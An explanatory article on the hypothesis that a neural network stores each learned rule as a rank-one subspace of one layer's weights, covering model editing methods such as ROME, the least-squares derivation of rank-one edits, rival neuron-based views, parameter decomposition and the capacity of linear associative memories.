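# Rank-one subspaces of neural network weights as the storage unit for a single learned rule

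## What the hypothesis says and the ideas it needs

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of these numbers together without labelling them, so it is hard to tell which part of the weights accounts for which behaviour. The rank-one hypothesis is that a single learned rule corresponds to a single, very thin slice of one layer's weights, called a rank-one subspace.

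The simplest illustration is a network that draws horses. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used StyleGANv2, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures, trained on two million images of horses. No horse in those images wore a hat, and the network never drew one that did. The researchers pasted a rider's helmet onto the head of one generated horse, marked four other horse heads to show where the change should apply, and altered the weights of a single layer along a single direction. The network then drew hats on horses of many shapes, in many poses and settings. The edit had changed something like the rule "at a horse's head, draw no hat", and the network applied the new version to every new horse it drew.

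A rule here is a dependable mapping from a condition that a layer detects in its input to the output the layer then produces. On his blog, Bau (2020) described the stored pairs as linking "meaningful conditions with visible consequences". The idea also applies to language models, where the condition might be the name "Space Needle" and the output might be whatever leads the model to continue with "Seattle".

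Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), states the general hypothesis that "a single rule should correspond to a rank-one subspace" of a layer's weights. Bau derived this prediction from a simplified mathematical model of a layer and then tested it by editing. He wrote that his method changes only some specific kinds of rules, and he also used the phrase "some rules" on his summary page for the thesis.

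### Reading one direction, writing another

A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers called a vector, by a matrix W, and most layers then apply a nonlinear step. The input vector is the key, k, and the vector that W should return for it is the value, v, so that v = Wk. These are different from the "keys" and "values" in the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models. In one example from Bau and colleagues, the key has 512 entries, describing one location in the unfinished picture, and the value has 2,304, describing a small patch of the next stage. W therefore has 2,304 rows and 512 columns, or about 1.18 million weights.

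The simplest matrix of this shape is an outer product, Λdᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of Λ times the j-th number of d. Multiplied by a key, it gives

(Λdᵀ)k = Λ(d·k).

The matrix thus takes the dot product of the key with d, which gives one number, and outputs Λ scaled by that number. With d = (1, 0, 2) and Λ = (3, −1), the key (1, 5, 0) produces (3, −1), while the key (2, 7, −1) produces the zero vector because its dot product with d is zero. An outer product responds only to the component of its input along one direction, and its output is always a multiple of one vector.

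The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so a nonzero outer product has rank one, and the matrix in the example can have rank up to 512. Any matrix can be split into a sum of rank-one matrices, so being able to split trained weights this way is not evidence for the hypothesis. Above rank one, there are infinitely many ways to do the split. Training by gradient descent, the standard procedure, produces one of them. When it corrects a linear layer on one input, it adds the outer product of an error signal and that input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value system over its training datapoints. The hypothesis needs each piece to correspond to a rule, but these pieces correspond to training examples, and thousands of horse pictures will each have added one.

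A rank-one subspace is the set of all matrices Λdᵀ, where d is a fixed input direction and Λ can be any vector. It is closed under addition, as a subspace must be, because Λ₁dᵀ + Λ₂dᵀ = (Λ₁ + Λ₂)dᵀ. The set of all rank-one matrices is not a subspace, because two rank-one matrices usually add up to a matrix of rank two. In the example, the rank-one subspace has 2,304 free numbers out of 1.18 million, or one in 512.

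The vector d determines when a change applies, and Λ determines what the change is. A helmet, a crown or a bare head for the horse would each need a different Λ but the same d, because d picks out horses' heads. Bau and colleagues compute d as C⁻¹k∗, where k∗ is the key for the condition and C is a matrix of statistics on all the keys the layer receives, so d does not depend on the desired output. This is why Bau writes in the slides for a talk, *Rewriting Generative Networks*, that "The update direction d is the rule." Taken literally, this slightly overstates the role of d, because a rule must also specify what happens when its condition is met.

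### Three claims inside one sentence

"Correspond" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The weakest meaning is the *sufficiency claim*, that a change confined to one rank-one subspace is enough to change one rule. Testing it requires measuring generalisation (whether the change reaches every case of the rule) and specificity (whether it leaves everything else alone). If someone edits a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also give directions to Rome when asked how to visit the tower, but it should not move other tourist attractions there. An edit that passes both tests supports sufficiency. Strong evidence against sufficiency would be that even the best possible Λ misses cases or spoils other output, while a higher-rank change in the same layer succeeds. If the higher-rank change also fails, the problem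 may be the choice of layer or examples.

The *storage claim* is that the trained weights already hold the rule as one rank-one term before any edit. Sufficiency concerns only the weights after an edit, so it doesn't establish the storage claim. In the horse example, the original network may have had no entry for "horse's head, no hat", and may have produced bare heads only because nothing drew a hat. The edit would then have added a new rule. Its success would show that such a rule can be added to the layer and that d singles out horses' heads fairly well, but not how the network stored anything before the edit.

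In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) conjecture that any one of a language model's middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was already stored there.

Evidence that one piece of the weights stores a rule has to come from a method that splits up the trained weights without using any information about the rule. Removing one of the resulting pieces should disable the rule and affect little else, and removing unrelated pieces should leave the rule working. The claim fails if the rule still works without the piece that supposedly stores it, or if it needs several pieces together, perhaps in several layers.

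The strongest claim, the *one-to-one claim*, is that each rule has exactly one rank-one term and each term serves exactly one rule. Because it covers every rule and term, a single term shared between two rules refutes it, so it is more useful to ask how common such sharing is. The claim would be supported if researchers found one term per rule and one rule per term, and got the same result when they repeated the decomposition from a different random start. However, it is unclear how to count rules. "Horses wear no hats" could be one rule, or it could be two, one for horses in profile and another for horses seen from the front. In the hat edit, the person making the edit settled this by choosing which heads to mark. Testing the claim requires a way to count rules that doesn't depend on counting the rank-one terms.

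The claims are not strictly ordered by strength. One-to-one implies storage, but storage does not quite imply sufficiency, because the term that holds a rule may also serve a second rule. Rewriting that term will then change both rules, and the edit will not be specific. Good edits can also exist without storage.

### From matrix memories to trained weights

Bau credits the mathematics to Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson, who in 1972 each proposed treating a matrix as a memory that returns a stored value when multiplied by its key. They used this linear associative memory to reason about what a single-layer network could do and how it might be organised. If the keys are all at right angles to one another and have length one, and the matrix is the sum of the outer products vkᵀ of each stored value v and its key k, recall is perfect. All three claims are then true by construction, but this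 is not guaranteed in real layers.

Bau and colleagues brought the idea to modern image generators in 2020. They assumed that a layer is meant to recall its values with as little error as possible, and found that a rank-one change overwrites one value while disturbing the others least. In 2022 Meng and colleagues applied the same algebra to GPT language models with Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which rewrites one fact by adding a rank-one matrix to one layer. On their project page, they describe individual memories as "rank-one slices of parameter space" and say that experiments confirm this view. In those experiments, the edits generalised and stayed specific. This is good evidence that a rank-one change is sufficient to rewrite a fact, but successful edits alone do not establish that the memory itself is stored as a rank-one slice.

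Work that bears more directly on storage began in 2025, and it did not start from associative memories. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method for splitting a trained network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible active on any one input. These components could have any rank. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced them with rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, largely because optimising full matrices wastes computation if most components have low rank anyway. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a descendant of the method to a small, four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

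In this line of work, the rank-one shape is partly an assumption made for economy. The method can return only rank-one pieces, so finding them is not evidence for the hypothesis, though how they behave can be. Bushnaq and colleagues also provide a step that groups subcomponents into larger components, for mechanisms that need more than one. They report that they seldom used it, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable without grouping. This supports the storage claim only mildly, since a piece can be easy to interpret and still hold only part of a rule.

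The more recent *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) treats each piece as a read direction, a write direction and a function of the whole token sequence that determines whether the piece takes part at a given point in the text. If much of a rule's condition depends on that function, d alone cannot express the condition.

### Neurons and distributed patterns as rivals

The most direct competitor is the single neuron. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied the layers that hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Such a layer consists of two matrices with a row of hidden neurons between them. Each neuron has a vector of incoming weights, which determines what activates it, and a vector of outgoing weights, which it adds to the layer's output in proportion to its activity. Geva and colleagues regard each neuron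 as one memory, the incoming weights being its key and the outgoing weights its value. (Their "key" is a row of weights; in ROME the key is the whole vector of neuron activities entering the second matrix.)

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text and had graduate students examine the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The link between these patterns and the next word was much weaker. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's outgoing weights most favoured matched the word that followed its top fragment in up to 3.5 per cent of cases, which is far above chance but much too low for a lookup table. In the lower ten layers, the figure was close to zero. A typical input activated hundreds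 of neurons per layer, and in at least about 68 per cent of examples the layer's leading prediction differed from that of every one of its neurons.

None of this looks like one rule per neuron. Its implications for the rank-one hypothesis are less clear, because a neuron is itself a special case of a rank-one term. The layer's second matrix is a sum of outer products, one for each neuron, in which the input direction d is that neuron's coordinate axis. Meng and colleagues, who note that their view differs from the per-neuron one, let d point anywhere, so a single direction may mix hundreds of neurons. A rule stored along such a direction would look like a composite to anyone examining neurons one at a time, and so would a rule with no compact location.

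Still, neurons are not arbitrary directions. In an experiment reported in Bau's thesis, the neurons in one layer of the image classifier AlexNet matched 72 human-recognisable visual concepts, while a random rotation of the same layer, which carries the same information, matched only 18. The per-neuron view also has recent support. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these memories are nearly as interpretable as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express activity as a few active features at a time.

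Bau and colleagues compared the two units, neurons and rank-one subspaces, in a network that sometimes added watermark text to its pictures of churches. In 1,000 images, the unmodified network produced 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 neurons most associated with the text removed all those in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Switching off 60 left 4 and began to distort the churches. A rank-one change left none. The comparison slightly favoured the rank-one method, because it could optimise what replaced the watermark, whereas the neurons could only be switched off.

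The opposite extreme is the distributed pattern, in which a rule is a property of the weights as a whole and no small part of them holds it. According to Bau's thesis, most neuroscientists lean towards a similar view of perception in the brain. If weights store rules this way, any low-rank edit will either leave much of a rule intact or damage a good deal else. The AlexNet comparison is evidence against the extreme version for what neurons represent, but it did not test how weights store rules. Some neuroscientists favour an intermediate view, a sparse code in which a few neurons act together. The equivalent for weights would be a rule held by three or four rank-one terms. That would refute the storage claim as stated, although the rule would still occupy a very small part of a matrix with a million weights.

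## Theory of storing one association in a weight matrix

The rank-one form came from solving a problem in linear algebra, not from inspecting trained networks. The problem is to find the change to a matrix that replaces one of its many stored associations and disturbs the others least. The short derivation shows where the update direction d comes from and how much one can conclude from an edit of this form.

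### From exact recall to least squares

Recall is perfect in the simplest matrix memory, where the keys k₁, k₂ and so on have length one and lie at right angles to one another. The reason is visible in the sum of outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by one of the keys, kⱼ, gives the sum of the terms vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ). Every dot product is zero except kⱼ·kⱼ, which is one, so the output is exactly vⱼ. Adding one more outer product to W stores another association, provided its key is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. A matrix with N columns has room for N such keys.

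Real keys overlap. For example, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) both have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. If their values are the single numbers v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 2, W has just one row, and the sum of outer products is (2.2, 1.6). This W returns 2.2 for k₁ instead of 1, and 2.6 for k₂ instead of 2, because each answer includes 60 per cent of the other key's value. *Learning in PDP Models*, a textbook chapter on simple networks of this kind, calls this "cross-talk". It shows that the output for any test key is a blend of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the test key.

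The remedy is to stop adding up outer products and instead choose the matrix that minimises the total squared error over all the pairs. Let K be the matrix whose columns are the keys, and V the matrix whose columns are the values. Setting the derivative of ‖V − WK‖² to zero gives the normal equation

W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ,

with the solution W₀ = VK⁺. Here K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, which equals the ordinary inverse when K has one and otherwise gives the best fit. For the two keys above, W₀ = (1, 1.75), and it returns 1 and 2 exactly. The overlap has done no harm.

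Overlapping keys are therefore not a problem in themselves. What matters is whether a key is a weighted sum of the others. If it is, its output is the same weighted sum of their outputs, and an arbitrary new value for it will spoil at least one of theirs. Since N dimensions hold at most N keys that are independent in this sense, a layer that receives more kinds of key than it has input dimensions generally has to settle for approximate recall. (How many associations fit under those conditions is a question about capacity and superposition.)

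### Overwriting one association

Now suppose that the value for one key, k∗, should become v∗. Bau and colleagues impose the new association as a strict requirement, W₁k∗ = v∗, and look for the matrix that satisfies it while keeping the squared error over the stored pairs as small as possible. Meng and colleagues write out the solution in full with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimising something subject to a constraint. The multiplier is a vector Λ with one entry for each number in the output, and the quantity to minimise is

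½‖WK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Wk∗ − v∗).

Setting its derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.

This is the normal equation with one extra term. Subtracting the equation for W₀, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves

(W₁ − W₀)C = Λk∗ᵀ.

The right-hand side is already an outer product. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C, which is symmetric, gives

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ,

and substituting this into W₁k∗ = v∗ gives

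Λ = (v∗ − W₀k∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The numerator is the difference between the desired and current outputs, and the denominator is a number that scales the change to remove that difference exactly.

W₁ is the best of all matrices that meet the requirement, not only among those that differ from W₀ by a rank-one matrix. The difference has rank one because the requirement concerns only one key. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) solves the same problem for a batch of keys, each with its own new value, and the resulting change can have a rank as high as the number of keys. The hypothesis about rules also assumes that a single key can stand in for every case of a rule, which the algebra does not show.

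The new value v∗ enters only through Λ, so the update direction d = C⁻¹k∗ depends only on the key and the key statistics. Every row of the weight change is a multiple of dᵀ. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on published edited models that uses this structure to score candidate keys by how closely they align with the edited key.

C determines how much the edit changes the outputs for other keys. The output for any other key k shifts by Λ(d·k), where d·k = k∗ᵀC⁻¹k. This equals the ordinary dot product of k∗ and k after whitening, which rescales the keys so that they vary equally in every direction. If many keys share a large component along some direction, C is large there and C⁻¹ is small, so d gives less weight to that component of k∗ and more to what distinguishes k∗ from other keys. If the keys are spread evenly, C is a multiple of the identity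 matrix and d points along k∗.

### A worked example

In the two-key example, suppose the value for k₂ changes from 2 to 3. C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), so d = C⁻¹k₂ = (0, 1.25). The value must increase by 1, and the dot product of d with k₂ is 1, so Λ is 1. The new matrix is (1, 1.75) + (0, 1.25) = (1, 3). It returns 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 for k₂ and still returns 1 for k₁, because d is perpendicular to k₁.

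An update along k₂ itself would also have given an output of 3 for k₂. The matrix would have become (1.6, 2.55), but the output for k₁, which the edit was not meant to change, would have risen from 1 to 1.6. That rise is 60 per cent of the change in the output for k₂.

Adding a third key, k₃ = (0.8, −0.6), gives more keys than dimensions. This key equals 1.25k₁ − 0.75k₂, so the outputs for k₁ and k₂ determine its output. If the output for k₂ rises by 1 and the output for k₁ stays the same, the output for k₃ must fall by 0.75, whatever the matrix's rank. C now has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), because the three keys together vary twice as much along the first axis as along the second, and d becomes (0.3, 0.8). After scaling, about 37 per cent of the change leaks to k₁ and −29 per cent to k₃.

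| Direction of the update | Leak to k₁ | Leak to k₃ | Sum of squared leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.25), computed without k₃ | 0% | −75% | 0.56 |
| (0.6, 0.8), which is k₂ itself | 60% | 0% | 0.36 |
| (0.3, 0.8), which is C⁻¹k₂ with all three keys | 37% | −29% | 0.22 |

The least-squares direction is the only one of the three that disturbs both of the other keys, yet it has the smallest total. A higher-rank change could not reduce that total, because this solution is the best among matrices of any rank. So when an edit to one key affects others, the cause may be that the keys are too crowded rather than that the edit's rank was too low.

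### Gradient steps as outer products

The outer products that gradient descent adds to a linear layer follow the delta rule, which goes back to work by Widrow and Hoff in 1960:

ΔW = ε(t − o)kᵀ,

where t is the target, o the actual output and ε a small step size. *Learning in PDP Models* reads this as storing an association between the input and the error. In a deep network an inner layer has no target of its own, but the gradient has the same form. If g is the derivative of the final loss with respect to the layer's output Wk, the derivative with respect to W is gkᵀ. For one example at one position, then, the gradient always has rank one.

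A gradient step points along k, while the least-squares edit points along C⁻¹k. A gradient step that corrects only the output for k₂ therefore also changes the output for k₁, by 60 per cent as much, as worked out above. Training reverses this change with further steps on k₁. If the training set contains only k₁ and k₂, the corrections eventually add up to (0, 1.25), which is 1.5625 times k₂ minus 0.9375 times k₁. The constrained solution finds the same direction in a single calculation, but training reaches it through many steps, none of which points along it.

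An example in the same chapter bears on the dispute over whether neurons or rank-one directions are the unit of storage. A network with four input units learns to answer + to the pattern (+, +, +, +) and − to the pattern (−, −, −, +). The first three inputs predict the answer equally well, and the delta rule settles on the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). If the second pattern is (−, +, +, +) instead, only the first input predicts the answer, and the weights become (1, 0, 0, 0). In this example, whether the learned direction coincides with a single unit or is spread over several depends on which inputs varied together in training. Someone examining one unit at a time would find the whole association in the second network, but only a third of it in any one unit of the first.

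In real training, the gradient is rarely rank-one, because a language model applies the same matrix at every position in the text. The gradient for a passage of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) is a sum of up to 1,000 outer products, and a batch adds together the sums from many passages. The rank can be as high as the number of outer products or the smaller dimension of the matrix, whichever is less.

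Adam, a widely used optimiser, averages gradients over many steps and then divides each entry of the average by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Dividing entry by entry can change a matrix's rank. For instance, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has rank one, but dividing its entries by those of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) gives rows (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), and the result has rank two. The rank-one gradient is therefore a poor reason to expect trained weights to contain one rank-one term for each rule.

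Some current models use a matrix as memory by design. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) reviews networks whose internal state is a matrix that changes with each new input and serves as short-term memory. In the simplest versions, the matrix accumulates outer products of values and keys, much as the orthogonal memory does. The hypothesis, however, concerns the weights that stay fixed after training, and the network's design does not guarantee that they have this structure.

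### Why success on one input proves nothing

For any single input and any target vector, some rank-one change to the matrix produces the target. The proof is one line. Pick any direction d whose dot product with k∗ is not zero, and set

W₁ = W₀ + (v∗ − W₀k∗)dᵀ / (d·k∗).

Multiplying the updated matrix by k∗ gives v∗. This holds for any W₀, including an untrained random matrix, and for almost every d. All three updates in the table succeed on k₂. If a researcher makes a rank-one change and the network then gives the desired answer to one prompt, that result is not evidence for the hypothesis, because it could have been predicted in advance.

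If several inputs have linearly independent keys, one can choose d to have any desired dot products with those keys. The keys in the relevant layer of GPT-2 XL, one of the language models that Meng and colleagues edited, have 6,400 entries. In principle, a single rank-one change there could add the same vector to the outputs for fifty arbitrary subjects with no rule in common, and leave the outputs for thousands of others unchanged. Tests of generalisation and specificity therefore need to use cases that played no part in choosing d.

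Meng and colleagues test their account of how the layer stores associations by checking whether an edit is both general and specific. They compute d from one subject's key and the general statistics, so paraphrases of a prompt and facts about other subjects are fair tests of it. An edit passes if d·k is close to d·k∗ for every case of the rule and close to zero for everything else. This depends on how the keys produced by the earlier layers lie relative to one another. A good result is therefore evidence that the network has already grouped the cases of the rule along a direction that the layer can use. It is weaker evidence about what W₀ holds, since the formula uses W₀ only to calculate the size of the correction.

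*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use. The direction has two parts. The inert part differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output, because the next matrix multiplies it to zero. The dormant part could steer the output but normally has the same value on both prompts. If the inert part is +1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and the dormant part is 0 on both, then copying the value along the combined direction from A to B raises both parts by 1. This activates the dormant part, and the model answers B as though it were A.

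The intervention created the connection, since the model had not been using that direction to tell the prompts apart. Makelov and colleagues show that an intervention of this type on a layer's activity has an approximately equivalent rank-one edit of the layer's weights. A rank-one edit can therefore work whether or not the weights already stored the fact. Makelov's group thinks this probably explains an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not appear to be stored.

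A more recent result illustrates how easily a rank-one change can look meaningful. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of such a context is equivalent to a rank-one change of weights. They consider a block in which an attention layer, which gathers information from elsewhere in the prompt, feeds a network whose first matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output at one token without the context, and a′ its output with the context. The block computes the same thing without the context as with it if W changes by

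ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This is the editing formula with a as the key, Wa′ as the desired value and the identity matrix in place of C. Of the changes that match the two outputs before the nonlinear step, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. Dherin and colleagues checked a version of the result in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

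Close agreement is expected because the result is an identity. Dherin and colleagues note that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, and that the model never actually makes the weight change. They also suggest that rank-one matrices may be central to how language models organise information, and that fact editing intervenes on the same mechanism as in-context learning. The identity supports neither suggestion, because it would also hold for a model that organised its information differently. Their comparison with fine-tuning is more informative, because the identity alone does not guarantee its outcome. In the regression task, the implied weight changes reduced the error much as ordinary gradient descent on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions. However, the experiment provides little evidence about what a trained language model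 stores in its weights.

Later work has extended the identity without changing this assessment. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, prove it for every position in the text, for later blocks and for a more realistic architecture. Their formula gives a rank-one change for any pair of inputs, one with context and one without. Each position needs a different change, and in the more realistic architecture the biases (constants added to the output) must also change. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the identity to a block modelled on Google's Gemma, which requires rank-one changes to two matrices and an adjustment to a third set of parameters.

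Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single weight change that would serve many inputs. The exact change depends on the token, so they fitted one fixed change, a "thought patch", to between 1 and 100 query tokens and tested it on 100 others. A patch fitted to few tokens worked well on those but badly on the rest, while one fitted to many also approximated the effect of the context on unseen tokens. Because the fit did not limit the patch's rank, the experiment shows that some fixed change can generalise in a one-layer model, but not that a rank-one change can.

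### What the derivation assumes

The derivation treats the layer as linear. When a nonlinear step follows the matrix, Bau and colleagues keep the same d and search numerically for the Λ that brings the layer's final output closest to the target. The guarantee of least disturbance then no longer applies in full, because it covers only the matrix's direct output, and a small change there can have a large effect on later layers, or none. Convolutional layers and transformers each need some further adaptation.

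A second assumption is that the weights already minimise squared error over the keys and values. There is no particular reason they should, since training minimises a loss at the end of the network and gives inner layers no target values. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the edit to preserve whatever the layer currently outputs. V then becomes W₀K, which the existing weights W₀ fit perfectly by definition, so the same formula follows for any W₀.

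This makes the editing method better justified, but it also removes a reason to believe that the matrix acts as a memory, because the formula now requires only that the matrix has some outputs worth preserving.

The formula also requires the same k∗ wherever a key appears in it. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that the original ROME code did not meet this requirement, and that the language model GPT-J collapsed during sequential edits. Using one key throughout preserved much more of the editing performance. The mismatch may do damage because, if the denominator contains some other key k′, the edit is multiplied by (d·k∗)/(d·k′), which grows without limit as d·k′ approaches zero.

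Finally, C must be invertible and well estimated. C is a sum of one outer product per key, so it is invertible once the sample contains as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues say that in practice the sample is much larger than this. A good estimate is harder to guarantee. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text, so the edit protects other kinds of text only to the extent that their keys resemble those in the sample.

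The risk of leakage is greatest for keys missing from the sample. Along a direction in which the sampled keys hardly vary, C is small and C⁻¹ is large, so d tends to point in that direction, and any unsampled key with a large component along it will receive much of the change. In the first row of the table, leaving k₃ out of C increased the leak to k₃ from −29 to −75 per cent, but testing only k₁ would have shown no leak.

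## Theory of when rules and rank-one terms fail to match

An edit starts from a chosen key and produces a rank-one matrix. The claim that rules and rank-one terms match one to one requires the reverse, recovering rules from a trained matrix, and this can fail even in networks simple enough to analyse on paper. Sometimes suitable terms exist but cannot be identified from the weights. In other cases, several rules share a term, or a rule has no single term.

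### Many splits of one matrix

Suppose that W is the sum of r outer products. Let the columns of A be their output vectors and the columns of B their input directions, so that W = ABᵀ. Then for any invertible r × r matrix M,

(AM)(BM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = AMM⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ,

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. The columns of AM and BM⁻ᵀ are mixtures of the old vectors, yet their outer products add up to exactly the same W. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the outer product of (1, 0) with itself plus that of (0, 1) with itself. It is also half the outer product of (1, 1) with itself plus half that of (1, −1) with itself. If a network had learned one rule for each input, the first split would display the two rules and the second would blend them, but the four entries of the matrix are the same either way.

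The singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one terms, usually gives a single answer because it requires the input directions to be at right angles to each other and the output vectors to be too. Rules need not meet that requirement, so finding the split that matches them takes information from outside the matrix.

The key statistics C give the update direction for a key that someone has already singled out, but they do not determine which keys to single out. In the identity example, if half the inputs are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), C is a multiple of the identity matrix. C is also a multiple of the identity matrix if half the inputs are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1), although these inputs lie along different directions.

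The number of terms each input needs does distinguish these cases. With the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split needs only one term per input, because the other term outputs zero, while the second split needs both. With the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second split needs only one term per input and the first needs both. Parameter decomposition uses this difference by looking for a split in which each input needs as few terms as possible.

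However, a decomposition can easily be sparse yet have nothing to do with how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate component for every training example, constructed to reproduce the network's output on that example alone. Each input needs only one component, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. To exclude it, they also require that removing the unused components in any combination, fully or partly, leave the network's final output unchanged.

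An example shows why this helps. Suppose inputs to the identity matrix can point anywhere in the plane, and someone proposes eight terms, each the outer product of a unit vector with itself, with the vectors spaced evenly over half a turn. An input along one of these directions gives the right output if only the matching term is on. With all eight on, the output is four times too large, so the proposal fails. Two further terms could correct the sum, but the network would also have to work without them. The same requirement rules out a pair of fictitious terms that cancel each other, because removing only one changes the output.

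The requirement that removing unused terms leave the output unchanged cannot be absolute. When many terms overlap, each unused one interferes slightly with the output, and these small errors mostly cancel. An adversary that removed only the terms with negative errors would leave the positive errors to add up, changing the output even if the decomposition were sensible. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of inputs. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs.

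Sparsity also doesn't help separate two rules that always operate together, because every mixture of their terms is then used equally often. One participant in the online discussion of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues expected the method to have trouble separating many circuits (sets of weights that together perform one computation) that are all active at every position in every text. It is unclear what evidence from the network's ordinary operation could show how to separate them.

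### More associations than dimensions

A matrix with N columns can recall arbitrary values exactly for at most N independent keys. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) give the same limit of N vectors for a memory with N² weights that reconstructs stored patterns. They add that the simple outer-product rule of Hopfield networks, a type of associative memory from 1982, can store only about 0.15N binary vectors.

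Many tasks do not need exact recall. To name the city where the Space Needle stands, a language model only has to give "Seattle" a higher score than every other word. Each association therefore imposes a set of inequalities on the matrix instead of fixing an exact output vector, so some interference is tolerable. In 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product of only about 0.03, so a very large number of keys can overlap slightly and still be easy to tell apart. Storing more features or associations than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions, is called superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

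Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, work out how much a matrix can hold under this looser standard. Their memory has p keys and p values, all of them random vectors with d entries, and a d × d matrix W. The score of a value u for a key k is uᵀWk, and the memory works if every key gives its own value the highest score. The quantity that matters is the load,

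α = p log p / d²,

with the natural logarithm. As d grows, a matrix that gets every association right almost certainly exists if the load is below 1/2, and almost certainly does not if the load is above 1/2. For d = 1,000 the threshold corresponds to about 46,500 associations, compared with 1,000 orthogonal keys.

| Memory with d = 1,000 | Threshold load | Approximate number of associations |
|---|---|---|
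| Exact recall with orthogonal keys | – | 1,000 |
| Plain sum of outer products | 1/8 | 13,200 |
| Best matrix of rank 250 | 0.31 | 30,000 |
| Best matrix of rank 500 | 0.46 | 43,000 |
| Best matrix of any rank | 1/2 | 46,500 |

A rough calculation shows where the two simple fractions come from. If the matrix is scaled so that the scores of wrong values have a standard deviation of one, the largest of p such scores is about √(2 log p), and the right value must score higher than that. With a plain sum of outer products, the right values score d/√p on average, but interference gives their scores a standard deviation of one too, so the lowest is about √(2 log p) below the average. Recall therefore starts to fail when d/√p drops to 2√(2 log p), which is a load of 1/8.

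No matrix can noticeably improve the average score, but a better matrix can reduce the scatter. If every right value scores just above √(2 log p), the average only has to reach that level, and the load can rise to 1/2. Giorlandino and colleagues found this pattern in memories they trained. The wrong scores kept their bell-shaped distribution, while training pushed the right scores just past its upper end. In a memory close to capacity, the right scores are therefore only slightly above the highest wrong ones, and a small disturbance from an edit elsewhere could change an answer.

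According to Giorlandino and colleagues, Cabannes and colleagues introduced this type of problem in 2024 and studied it with a small, fixed number of possible outputs. Nichani and colleagues (2025) then allowed as many outputs as inputs. They proved the plain sum of outer products succeeds if d² exceeds p by a factor of some power of log p, and their experiments suggested that trained matrices reach their limit when d² is comparable to p log p. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated a threshold of 1/2 for a simplified version in which each key has its own set of competing values. Barnfield and colleagues (2026) have since proved that the threshold is the same when all keys share the same values.

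The rank-limited rows of the table concern matrices of the form W = QRᵀ, where Q and R have m columns each. Such a matrix is equivalent to two linear layers with m units between them, and each unit contributes one rank-one term. With m = 250, about 30,000 associations pass through 250 units, or 120 per unit. The units cannot each hold one association, and mixing them with an invertible M changes their individual contributions without changing W. (That no matrix of this rank can do better is proven only for the simplified version.)

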